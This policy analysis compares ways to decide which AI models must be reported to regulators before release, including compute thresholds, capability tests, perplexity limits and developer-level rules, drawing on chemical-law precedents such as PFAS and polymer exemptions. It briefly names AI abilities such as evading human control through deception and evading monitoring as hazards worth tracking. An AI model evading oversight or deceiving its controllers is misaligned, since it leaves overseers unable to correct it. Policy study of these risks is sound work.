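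President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the main EU figure, but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold was a crude way to account for hazard, since a small model trained on genomes may be more worrying than a large one trained on novels. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

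California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both kept the higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations (Sexton, 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*), and neither lets officials designate a smaller model because of its capabilities. Both laws mainly require developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and California's heavier duties also depend on the developer's revenue. The laws are more useful here as evidence of where legislators have been willing to set a threshold than as examples of premarket notice.

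All these figures are total numbers of operations, so even a slow computer can reach 10²⁶ if it runs for long enough. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, instead defines FLOPs as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed. Biden's order also used a speed, but for data centres, with a reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second.

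### Counting one model

Suppose a developer plans a model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters (400 billion) and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens of training data (15 trillion). The approximation for language models gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The 6 comes from the two parts of each training step. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. The total training compute is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one, so the developer would have to notify the European Commission but would fall outside both state laws.

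The developer can check the figure against its hardware. The formula in the Commission's guidelines multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With 16,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40 percent of that in practice, the run will take about 65 days. An outsider who knows the size of the data centre and the length of the run can make a rough estimate of the compute without seeing the model.

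*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, tested the short formula on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 percent. The difference can be larger when some inputs are guesses, but it is usually no more than a factor of two.

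Such an estimate is accurate enough for most models, but not for those near a threshold. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent. With that margin of error, the worked example could be anywhere from 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 4.7 × 10²⁵, a range that crosses neither threshold. But a developer who honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ could actually have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold.

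The larger disputes are about which operations to count. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers fine-tuning and, unless the data is public, the compute used to generate synthetic training data (text or other material produced by a model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. If it builds a model by merging the weights of earlier ones, it also has to count the compute that went into those.

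The guidelines don't count compute used for safety testing, failed experiments or training helper models, such as those that score answers during training. They also exclude compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, because nobody could reliably tell that data apart from the rest of the internet. A developer just above the threshold could therefore lower its count by publishing its synthetic data, although its competitors would then have the data too. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of this kind will encourage designs that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

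California's law counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, and doesn't mention synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and receives a reward for good answers. If the developer in the example later used another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.06 × 10²⁶ and the same model would cross California's threshold. The EU has a separate test for changes made by a different company, which takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

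A compute figure is harder to dispute than a judgement about danger, but somebody still has to check it. In the hardware paper, Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both kinds of estimate and look for mismatches. Regulators could also ask cloud companies for the usage records they already keep for billing. However, a determined developer could split a training run between several cloud companies, and about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

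### More capability from the same compute

A tonne of benzene is as poisonous today as it was when REACH began, but each year developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of compute, because they keep finding better data and training methods.

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the beginning of 2024 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later. A model trained with that smaller amount would still be just above the European threshold, but models with the same ability would have dropped below the American one almost immediately.

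In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. V3 uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and the formula counts only those in use. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. V3 stayed below the threshold because it used less compute, not because of a loophole, and it still scored close to the leading models of the time on many tests.

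Supporters of compute thresholds can reasonably reply that the first model to reach a new level of ability will probably be very large, so the threshold will catch it, if recent trends continue. Erben and colleagues note that companies have tended to put their efficiency gains into larger models instead of saving the money, and the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. But models that reach the same level a year or two later, with much less compute, will go unreported. This may be acceptable if the regulator mainly wants early warning, but not if the danger lies in many people having the ability, because then the later, cheaper models matter most.

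Distillation makes the problem worse. Suppose the developer uses its 400-billion-parameter model to generate 5 trillion tokens of private training text, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on all of it. The training takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating the text takes another 4 × 10²⁴, at two operations per parameter for each token. The EU guidelines count both, so the small model's total is 4.9 × 10²⁴, about half the threshold. They don't count the 3.6 × 10²⁵ used to train the larger model, even though much of the small model's ability comes from it.

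The Commission had some reason to leave out the parent model's compute. If it counted, almost any model distilled from a frontier model would be above the threshold, including those small enough to run on a phone. New York's legislature tried a compromise in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated changes. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

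### Compute spent on answers

The third objection is that a developer or customer can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that existing compute thresholds don't mention this. Ansari suggests that an ability which needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ when the model works for longer on each answer. These numbers are illustrative and weren't measured on a particular pair of models, so the hundredfold gap is uncertain. But the direction of the effect is well established, since developers now sell reasoning models on the basis that longer reasoning gives better results.

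In the worked example, the model takes about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each token, so a thousand-token answer takes 8 × 10¹⁴. If a customer lets it reason for a million tokens and make a hundred attempts, the task requires 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred thousand times as many. The training figure in the developer's notice would be the same in both cases. The customer may also decide on the longer run months after release, too late for a premarket notice to help.

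Erben and colleagues reply that the best results still seem to require long, expensive initial training, and that later work builds on it. That was a fair reading of the evidence in early 2025. But they acknowledged that it might date quickly, and said they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. They also said compute thresholds would become useless if developers kept reusing the same large models and improving them cheaply afterwards, though they saw no sign of this at the time. Belfield's case depends on the same assumption, that more compute will remain the main route to better models, and Belfield says the case would be much weaker otherwise.

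Besides total training compute, a regulator could ask developers to report the largest amount of compute per answer that they used in their own tests, and whether customers will be able to exceed it. That would help the regulator interpret the notice, but it wouldn't help with models below the threshold, since their developers don't file.

### Moving the line

One response is to tie the threshold to the frontier. Erben and colleagues discuss setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ and the worked example would fall below it. If the largest run then grew fourfold in a year, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10²⁶.

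A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and thinks that, if the trend holds, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will be possible by 2030, 20,000 times the present EU threshold. A moving threshold would keep the number of filings manageable, but a developer couldn't be sure when it began planning whether its model would be covered. A leading lab could also influence other developers' duties by choosing when to announce a large run.

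The threshold would also move in the wrong direction for anyone worried about a particular danger. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP can help a beginner make a pathogen, it doesn't become safer because a rival has trained a model ten times larger. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold over time, while growth at the frontier is a reason to raise it. Legislators therefore have to decide whether they want notice of the most advanced models or of every model with a given capability. Erben and colleagues choose the first, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP.

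An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and also any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024. The second clause would have kept up with better training methods, but developers would have had to predict test results to know whether it applied. The final bill dropped that clause and covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP and the compute cost more than $100 million. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, this change would have had the opposite effect, because compute tends to get cheaper and the cost test would have exempted more and more large models.

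Regular revision is simpler, and Erben and colleagues propose a review twice a year, but the record so far isn't encouraging. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the figure among those priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. By a count that Sexton cites, more than 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by June 2025, and only a handful had passed 10²⁶. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly because of late technical standards and other implementation problems, but in September the threshold was still 10²⁵.

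Chemical regulators haven't revised their thresholds any faster. The American low volume limit has stayed at 10,000 kilograms since 1995, and the REACH bands date from 2006. The American and Korean changes both raised the threshold, which exempted more companies from the full filing. Chemical regulators could leave their thresholds alone for decades because a tonne always means the same thing. An AI regulator can't wait that long, so a legislature that wants frequent revision probably has to put a date for it in the law. California has partly done this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

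The more modest reply is to use compute only as a first filter. Ansari reaches this position in *Beyond Training* after setting out the case against thresholds, and Bommasani and colleagues say that policymakers should be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold value. Developers above the threshold would file, and the regulator would then assess the model's capabilities to decide whether it needs closer attention. The developer of a harmless large model would have to make one filing, but a dangerous small model would escape review unless the regulator had another way to select it.

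Chemical law can usually cover a dangerous substance even when the quantity is below the threshold. The EPA, for example, denies the low volume exemption to PFAS however little of it a company makes. The EU can similarly designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if its abilities justify it. California and New York have no such power. If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and it proved very good at designing pathogens, officials in those states would need a new statute to apply their frontier rules to it.

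## The case for a capability threshold: hazard classes and model tests

A capability threshold would cover the pathogen-designing model that the California and New York laws do not. Governments want notice of frontier models because some may help people make weapons or break into computer networks. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls compute, the number of operations used in training, a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. It warns that definitions built on stacked proxies tend to drift from their purpose. Measuring capability directly removes one of the proxies.

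Recent evidence has strengthened this argument since legislators chose their compute figures. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, and often far less. They included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. That would put them below the thresholds in California and New York, unless later training, which California also counts, takes the total over. A threshold meant to single out the most capable models works poorly if those models can fall below it.

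### When a small quantity is no excuse

Chemical regulators have long considered some substances too worrying for the exemptions that let companies skip the full notice when production is small or well contained. Since January 2025, the EPA has refused those exemptions to every new PFAS, whatever the quantity. It rejects the application on receipt, and the company has to file a full premanufacture notice (PMN) instead.

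The EPA classifies a molecule as PFAS if its structure contains at least one of three specified arrangements of carbon and fluorine. A chemist can check this on paper before the substance is made. The bar also covers a substance whose expected breakdown products, byproducts or impurities are PFAS, so a company can't avoid it by making a non-PFAS substance that later turns into one.

The EPA (2024) said in the rule's preamble that it adopted the rule because it couldn't clear PFAS in time, not because it had found that all PFAS are dangerous. It may grant an exemption only if it concludes within 30 days that the chemical will not present an unreasonable risk, and most PFAS have too little data on toxicity and exposure for that. Between 2021 and the final rule, it reviewed eight low volume applications for PFAS, and none qualified. An exemption also doesn't let the EPA order tests or add the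 restrictions it could impose after a full notice. When companies objected that PFAS are too varied for a single class, the EPA agreed that they vary and said this was a reason to review each one properly.

The rule requires a full review of a PBT only if the EPA expects releases to the environment and potentially unreasonable exposures, so a PBT that stays inside sealed semiconductor equipment may still qualify for an exemption. *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, the EPA's summary for the public, describes the rule more broadly, saying that PBTs always go through the full review. The EPA also has to review the application before it knows whether the chemical is a PBT. If it can't score one of the characteristics, such as how far the substance builds up in living things, it treats the chemical as a potential PBT.

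An AI law could copy either approach. The PFAS approach defines a class by something the developer knows from the design, as President Biden's order did when it set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The PBT approach depends on properties that someone has to assess. Most proposed capability thresholds resemble the PBT rule, but the EPA can apply that rule only because the company has already sent it an application.

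### Polymers, and a class of low concern

The polymer exemption instead uses low hazard to free a class of substances from notice. Polymers are large molecules built from repeating units, as in most plastics. They don't easily pass through cell membranes, so the EPA expects most polymers to be less toxic than the small molecules they are made from. Since 1995 a company has been able to make a qualifying polymer without telling the agency beforehand. The company checks for itself that the polymer meets the criteria, keeps the records, and reports early the next year how many exempt polymers it has started making.

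The main criteria are the average weight of the molecules, measured in daltons (a hydrogen atom weighs about one), and the share of small fragments among them. The share of small fragments matters because they are the most likely to get into the body.

| Average molecular weight | Fragments below 500 daltons | Fragments below 1,000 daltons | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to under 10,000 | Under 10 percent | Under 25 percent | Limits on chemically reactive groups |
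| 10,000 or more | Under 2 percent | Under 5 percent | None on reactive groups |

Polyesters made only from ingredients on an approved list also qualify. Several kinds of polymer don't qualify, whatever their size. These include most that carry a positive charge (which can be toxic to aquatic life), those designed or expected to break down, those made from ingredients that aren't on the Inventory, and very large ones that absorb water.

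In 2010 the EPA removed polymers containing certain fluorinated groups from the exemption because it could no longer conclude that they would not present an unreasonable risk. By then companies had been able to use the exemption for 15 years without describing each polymer to the agency. Exempting a low-concern class saves companies and the regulator work, but if the regulator later reconsiders the exemption, it knows very little about the substances covered.

 

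Small models would be the natural class of AI models to exempt, though the exemption would be harder to justify than the one for polymers. A polymer's size protects people through a known mechanism, but no such mechanism makes a small model safe. Distillation also keeps making small models more capable.

### Dangerous skills in law and company policy

President Biden's 2023 order included a hazard definition alongside its compute figures. It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Like the PFAS rule, the definition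 also took account of what a product might turn into, because it included models that someone could easily modify to gain such abilities.

But the order used its interim compute figures to decide who had to report, because the drafters needed a number that a company could check, and their description of the danger didn't provide one.

The EU gives its hazard test more legal force. To designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Commission considers seven criteria in an annex to the AI Act:

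- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously it can act
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It doesn't have to show that the model reached a particular score. That flexibility helps with an unusual model, but a developer below the compute threshold can't tell from the list whether the Commission will designate its model.

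A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption under Article 52 by submitting arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, the model keeps its systemic-risk status. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. In both cases the regulator already knows about the model, and a successful rebuttal removes the heavier duties but doesn't cancel the notice.

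AI companies have written capability thresholds for their own use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, each of which ties stronger security and deployment controls to such thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covered biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counted as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones.

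Anthropic's rules in 2025 called for stronger protections once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. When the company released Claude Opus 4 that May, it had not established that the model had crossed this threshold, but it applied the protections because it could no longer rule that out.

A law could borrow these thresholds and require notice whenever a model reaches one under the company's own framework. But the company writes the framework. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that these documents often set very high levels for unacceptable risk and contain vague claims about how well safeguards work. If reaching a threshold also meant filing with a regulator, companies would have another reason to set it high.

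### Within a year of the best model

Another approach is to compare a model with its competitors. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its scores across a wide range of benchmarks are no more than a year behind the best available. They propose this definition for deciding what independent auditors should examine, but it could equally be used to decide what developers must report before release. They chose capability over compute because capability relates more directly to risk, and they include systems because added tools can extend what a model does.

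The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar definition. It covers any general-purpose model that does better, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities, than every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer can apply this definition without knowing about its rivals' unreleased models, because the comparison is with models already in wide use.

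The AI Act also contains a relative definition, which describes "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

A relative definition needs no permanent pass mark, so it still works when models max out an old benchmark. But its coverage depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the best score on some index rises from 100 to 120 in a year. Every system above 100 is then within a year of the frontier. If the best score rises only to 122 the following year, the cut-off rises to 120 and most of those systems are no longer covered, although none has become less capable. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and accept that proxies such as compute or revenue are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

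Whether an older model can safely leave the "frontier" category depends on whether the regulator is looking for unfamiliar models or hazardous ones. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses definitions based on how well regulators understand a model, and compares them with TSCA's treatment of unlisted chemicals as unknown risks. Under such a definition, a model can safely leave the category once officials are familiar with it. That isn't safe if the concern is hazard, because a model that can help make a pathogen can still do so after officials have become familiar with it.

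General benchmarks will also miss a specialised model that is excellent at designing toxins but mediocre at most other things. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting several thresholds, one for general ability and others for particular dangers, and requiring a report when a model meets any of them. This would catch specialised models but require more testing.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

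All these definitions need a measure of ability that companies and regulators accept. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. To calculate its loss, a tester takes text the model hasn't seen, notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the results:

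loss = average of −log p

perplexity = e^loss, if the logarithm is natural

If a model always gives the right token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, but no model can reach that on real text, because people's writing is never fully predictable.

OpenAI reported a log-perplexity, or loss, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and the company expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If those are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the mathematics model, which looks small beside the gain in ability.

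Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a good predictor. He wants developers to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits are meant to pace development, but a reporting law could use them too. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

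Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve, going back to the first Claude model in 2023. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most damaging problem with using loss as a reporting trigger is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures on a combined capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet it scored 137 against o3's 149. A perplexity threshold set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have required a notice for GPT-4.5 but not for the more capable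 o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training to raise the measured loss without making the model less capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the comic example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so would predict ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would be useful as one measure among several, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

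The third objection is that if the rule counts only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's ability once all its training is done, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

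Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki had already named in his own post, including advances outside pretraining and the trouble of comparing laboratories. The comparison problem is serious for a law. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A regulator would need a common test text and unit, and would have to keep the text secret so that nobody trained on it.

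A fixed perplexity threshold would go out of date as models improved. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that the capability of open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose about half as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent of the frontier's rate. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading closed models. If it does, models just outside the threshold would keep improving at roughly half the frontier's pace, and their developers would never have to report them.

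Perplexity is a better measure of pretraining than compute because it reflects improvements in data and methods that a count of operations doesn't reflect, but it can't replace tests of the finished model.

### Filing before the results are in

Suppose a law requires notice of any model that can significantly help a beginner make a pathogen. The developer doesn't know whether the law applies until it has tested the model, and it can't run the full tests until training is finished. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* concludes that capability definitions are hard to use for regulating development but can still work between training and release.

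A badly designed capability threshold also rewards developers for not testing their models, which may be a bigger problem than the delay. A developer that never looks for a dangerous ability never learns that it owes a notice, while a more careful competitor that tests its model and finds the ability has to file one.

Chemical law avoids most of this because a company usually files before anyone has settled how hazardous its substance is. The EPA's finding about a suspected PBT determines which review the chemical gets, but the company has already reported the chemical by then. Polymers are the exception, because a polymer's class determines whether the company has to give advance notice at all. But the polymer criteria rely on the chemical's composition and on measurements that a laboratory can make without testing for harm.

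**Forecasting** would let a developer estimate the answer early. It trains several small models, measures how their loss falls as compute rises, and extends the curve. A common form is:

loss = E + A × C⁻ᵇ

C is the training compute, E is the floor below which loss can't fall, and A and b are estimated from the small runs. Suppose runs of 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP give losses of 1.10, 1.00 and 0.92. These losses fit a floor of 0.60, with the excess above it shrinking by a fifth for each tenfold increase in compute. The forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP is then 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.80.

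Forecasts of a model's loss can be very accurate. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. But a law about pathogens needs a forecast of a particular skill, and skills change less predictably than loss. On one reasoning task, models had got worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Loss forecasts also don't account for the reinforcement learning that separated o1 from GPT-4o.

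REACH uses forecasts more cautiously. For older substances made at one to ten tonnes a year, it let companies submit a reduced data set unless computer models or other evidence predicted a serious hazard, such as cancer. Companies had to register either way. An AI regulator could similarly require early notice when a forecast is worrying, without exempting developers when it is reassuring.

**A duty to test above a low compute threshold** addresses the problem of developers avoiding a filing by choosing not to test. The law would require every developer of a model trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP to run specified tests and to file if the model reached a set level. DeepSeek would have had to test V3, which used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although it was well below the EU's threshold. Toh and Jain recommend using compute this way, as a floor for closer attention, and using tests of dangerous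 capabilities to decide the most serious cases.

Companies have used similar rules to schedule their own testing. In its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that adjusts for better methods) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy later that year used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. Both policies therefore covered models that can become more dangerous without a new pretraining run.

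The weakness of a capability threshold is that the developer runs the tests and benefits from a low score. It could use an inexperienced team or give the model too little time, and these tests aren't yet reliable enough for an outsider to be sure of detecting that. A developer whose model scores below the threshold should at least have to keep the results for inspection, as a company keeps its data on an exempt polymer, and preferably send the regulator a short report.

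**A presumption that the developer must rebut** keeps developers from avoiding the duty to file by not testing. Above the threshold, a developer has to file unless it produces results that rebut the presumption. The EU applies this kind of presumption to its heavier duties, and the EPA does something similar when it counts an unknown characteristic towards a possible PBT finding.

Proving that a model lacks an ability is difficult, however, and gets harder as models improve. Anthropic couldn't prove it for Claude Opus 4. If most developers end up in the same position, a rebuttable presumption will work much like a plain compute threshold with extra paperwork. Under an approval rule, failed rebuttals could hold back harmless models for months. Under a notification rule, a developer whose rebuttal fails only has to file one notice, so the presumption is the better choice. It should come with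 a duty to test models that fall below the threshold but are still large enough to be worrying.

A small model trained on genetic sequences could still stay below both thresholds. For such models, the PFAS rule is the more useful precedent. A developer knows what data it will use before training begins, so a law could require notice for this class of model at a much lower level of compute, without proof that a particular model is dangerous.

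## The case for regulating developers, and the case against premarket notice

Some people would stop looking for the right test of which models must be reported. Supporters of entity-based regulation want rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI, regardless of the characteristics of each model. Opponents of premarket notice think its burdens outweigh its benefits under any trigger.

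### Rules for the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, because each takes years to develop and its maker rarely does anything that makes a pill riskier after it leaves the factory. Banks and insurers mostly face rules that depend on the company's type and size, because a failure in a bank's internal processes can quickly make a safe financial product risky.

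They describe several dangers that a filing about a single model would miss. A developer might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might have a very capable agent with no information about making pathogens and a much weaker model with that information, which are dangerous only when someone uses them together. It might also run hundreds of small models in parallel on one task, each trained with too little compute to require a filing.

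Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development for general-purpose models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The dollar figure is an illustration, and a legislature could count computing costs alone or combine spending with a compute threshold. They expect a spending test to need fewer updates than a test based on models, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their products.

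A covered company would report at regular intervals on whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and on how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. These duties would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new tool, so the law would not have to define a new model.

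This is the most attractive part of the proposal, but it doesn't remove the need for a trigger. Somebody still has to judge before release whether a gain is "substantial", and much the same judgement makes capability thresholds hard to apply. The regular reports don't require that judgement, but they could arrive months after a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the measurement problems would remain, but argue that the law should at least not add an artificial dispute about where one model ends and the next begins. A spending test settles who has to report, but the date of a premarket notice still has to depend on something the company does with a product.

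### Revenue and spending

California's SB 53 assigns duties to developers based on both model training compute and company revenue. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the state's compute threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* reports that most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

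Legislators added the revenue test while the bill was moving through the legislature. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee set it at $100 million to avoid overburdening startups. By September the figure was $500 million. The committee's later analysis attributes several changes to opponents' concerns, including this increase and the removal of a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. New York has since adopted the same revenue test.

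A pending Michigan bill instead covers any developer that has spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all its models in the past 12 months. CSIS thinks the drafters wanted to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million but came out of a much more expensive series of experiments.

Revenue is easier to check than research spending because it appears in a company's accounts, but it measures sales. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell could be covered by a spending test but escape most of California's duties. This problem may be theoretical so far. In May 2026 Epoch AI listed only three models above California's compute threshold, all from OpenAI and xAI. Both companies expected revenues in the billions, so the revenue test exempted neither of them.

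A company could also try to split itself into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related businesses as one, and that an attempt would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

Chemical regulators have found it hard to establish how large a company is. REACH requires small companies to register like everyone else, but charges them lower fees. Between 2011 and 2015, ECHA checked 1,770 registrants' claims about their size and found that 58 percent were wrong, though the error rate had fallen to 35 percent by 2015, according to ECHA's *Report on the Operation of REACH and CLP 2016* (2016). Companies often ignored their ownership structure, and ECHA considered the official definition's rules on links between businesses too complicated. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to check, but it would need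 a clear definition of "affiliate" from the start.

### A small company with a dangerous model

One objection to any test of company size is that a small company can release a dangerous model. Governor Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, warning that small, specialised models could prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the expensive ones the bill covered. Chemical law largely reflects this concern. The EPA charges small companies less for a review but still requires them to file the notice.

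Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer to this problem. They say strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They would put more effort into protecting critical infrastructure from misuse. They still think the leading companies would need separate oversight, because those companies' systems would present risks that nobody had seen before.

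An earlier version of SB 53 had a partial remedy, which the legislature dropped. If the state's attorney general found that less well-funded developers might create a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to propose a response to the legislature. Extending the large developers' duties to less well-funded ones would still have required a new law.

The sensible course is to use both kinds of rule. Large developers would report on their activities as a whole, while anyone who trained a model in an especially worrying class, such as models of genetic sequences, would have to file a notice regardless of company size. The EPA similarly requires a full notice from every manufacturer of PFAS.

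### The charge against notice

In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the compute thresholds in current law. No model had reached 10²⁶ operations when the Biden administration chose that threshold, and Epoch AI expects more than 200 notable models to have passed it by 2030. Developers of harmless models would then face what Maldonado calls a "compliance tax" of audits, risk frameworks and reports, while cheaper models with the same abilities would be exempt.

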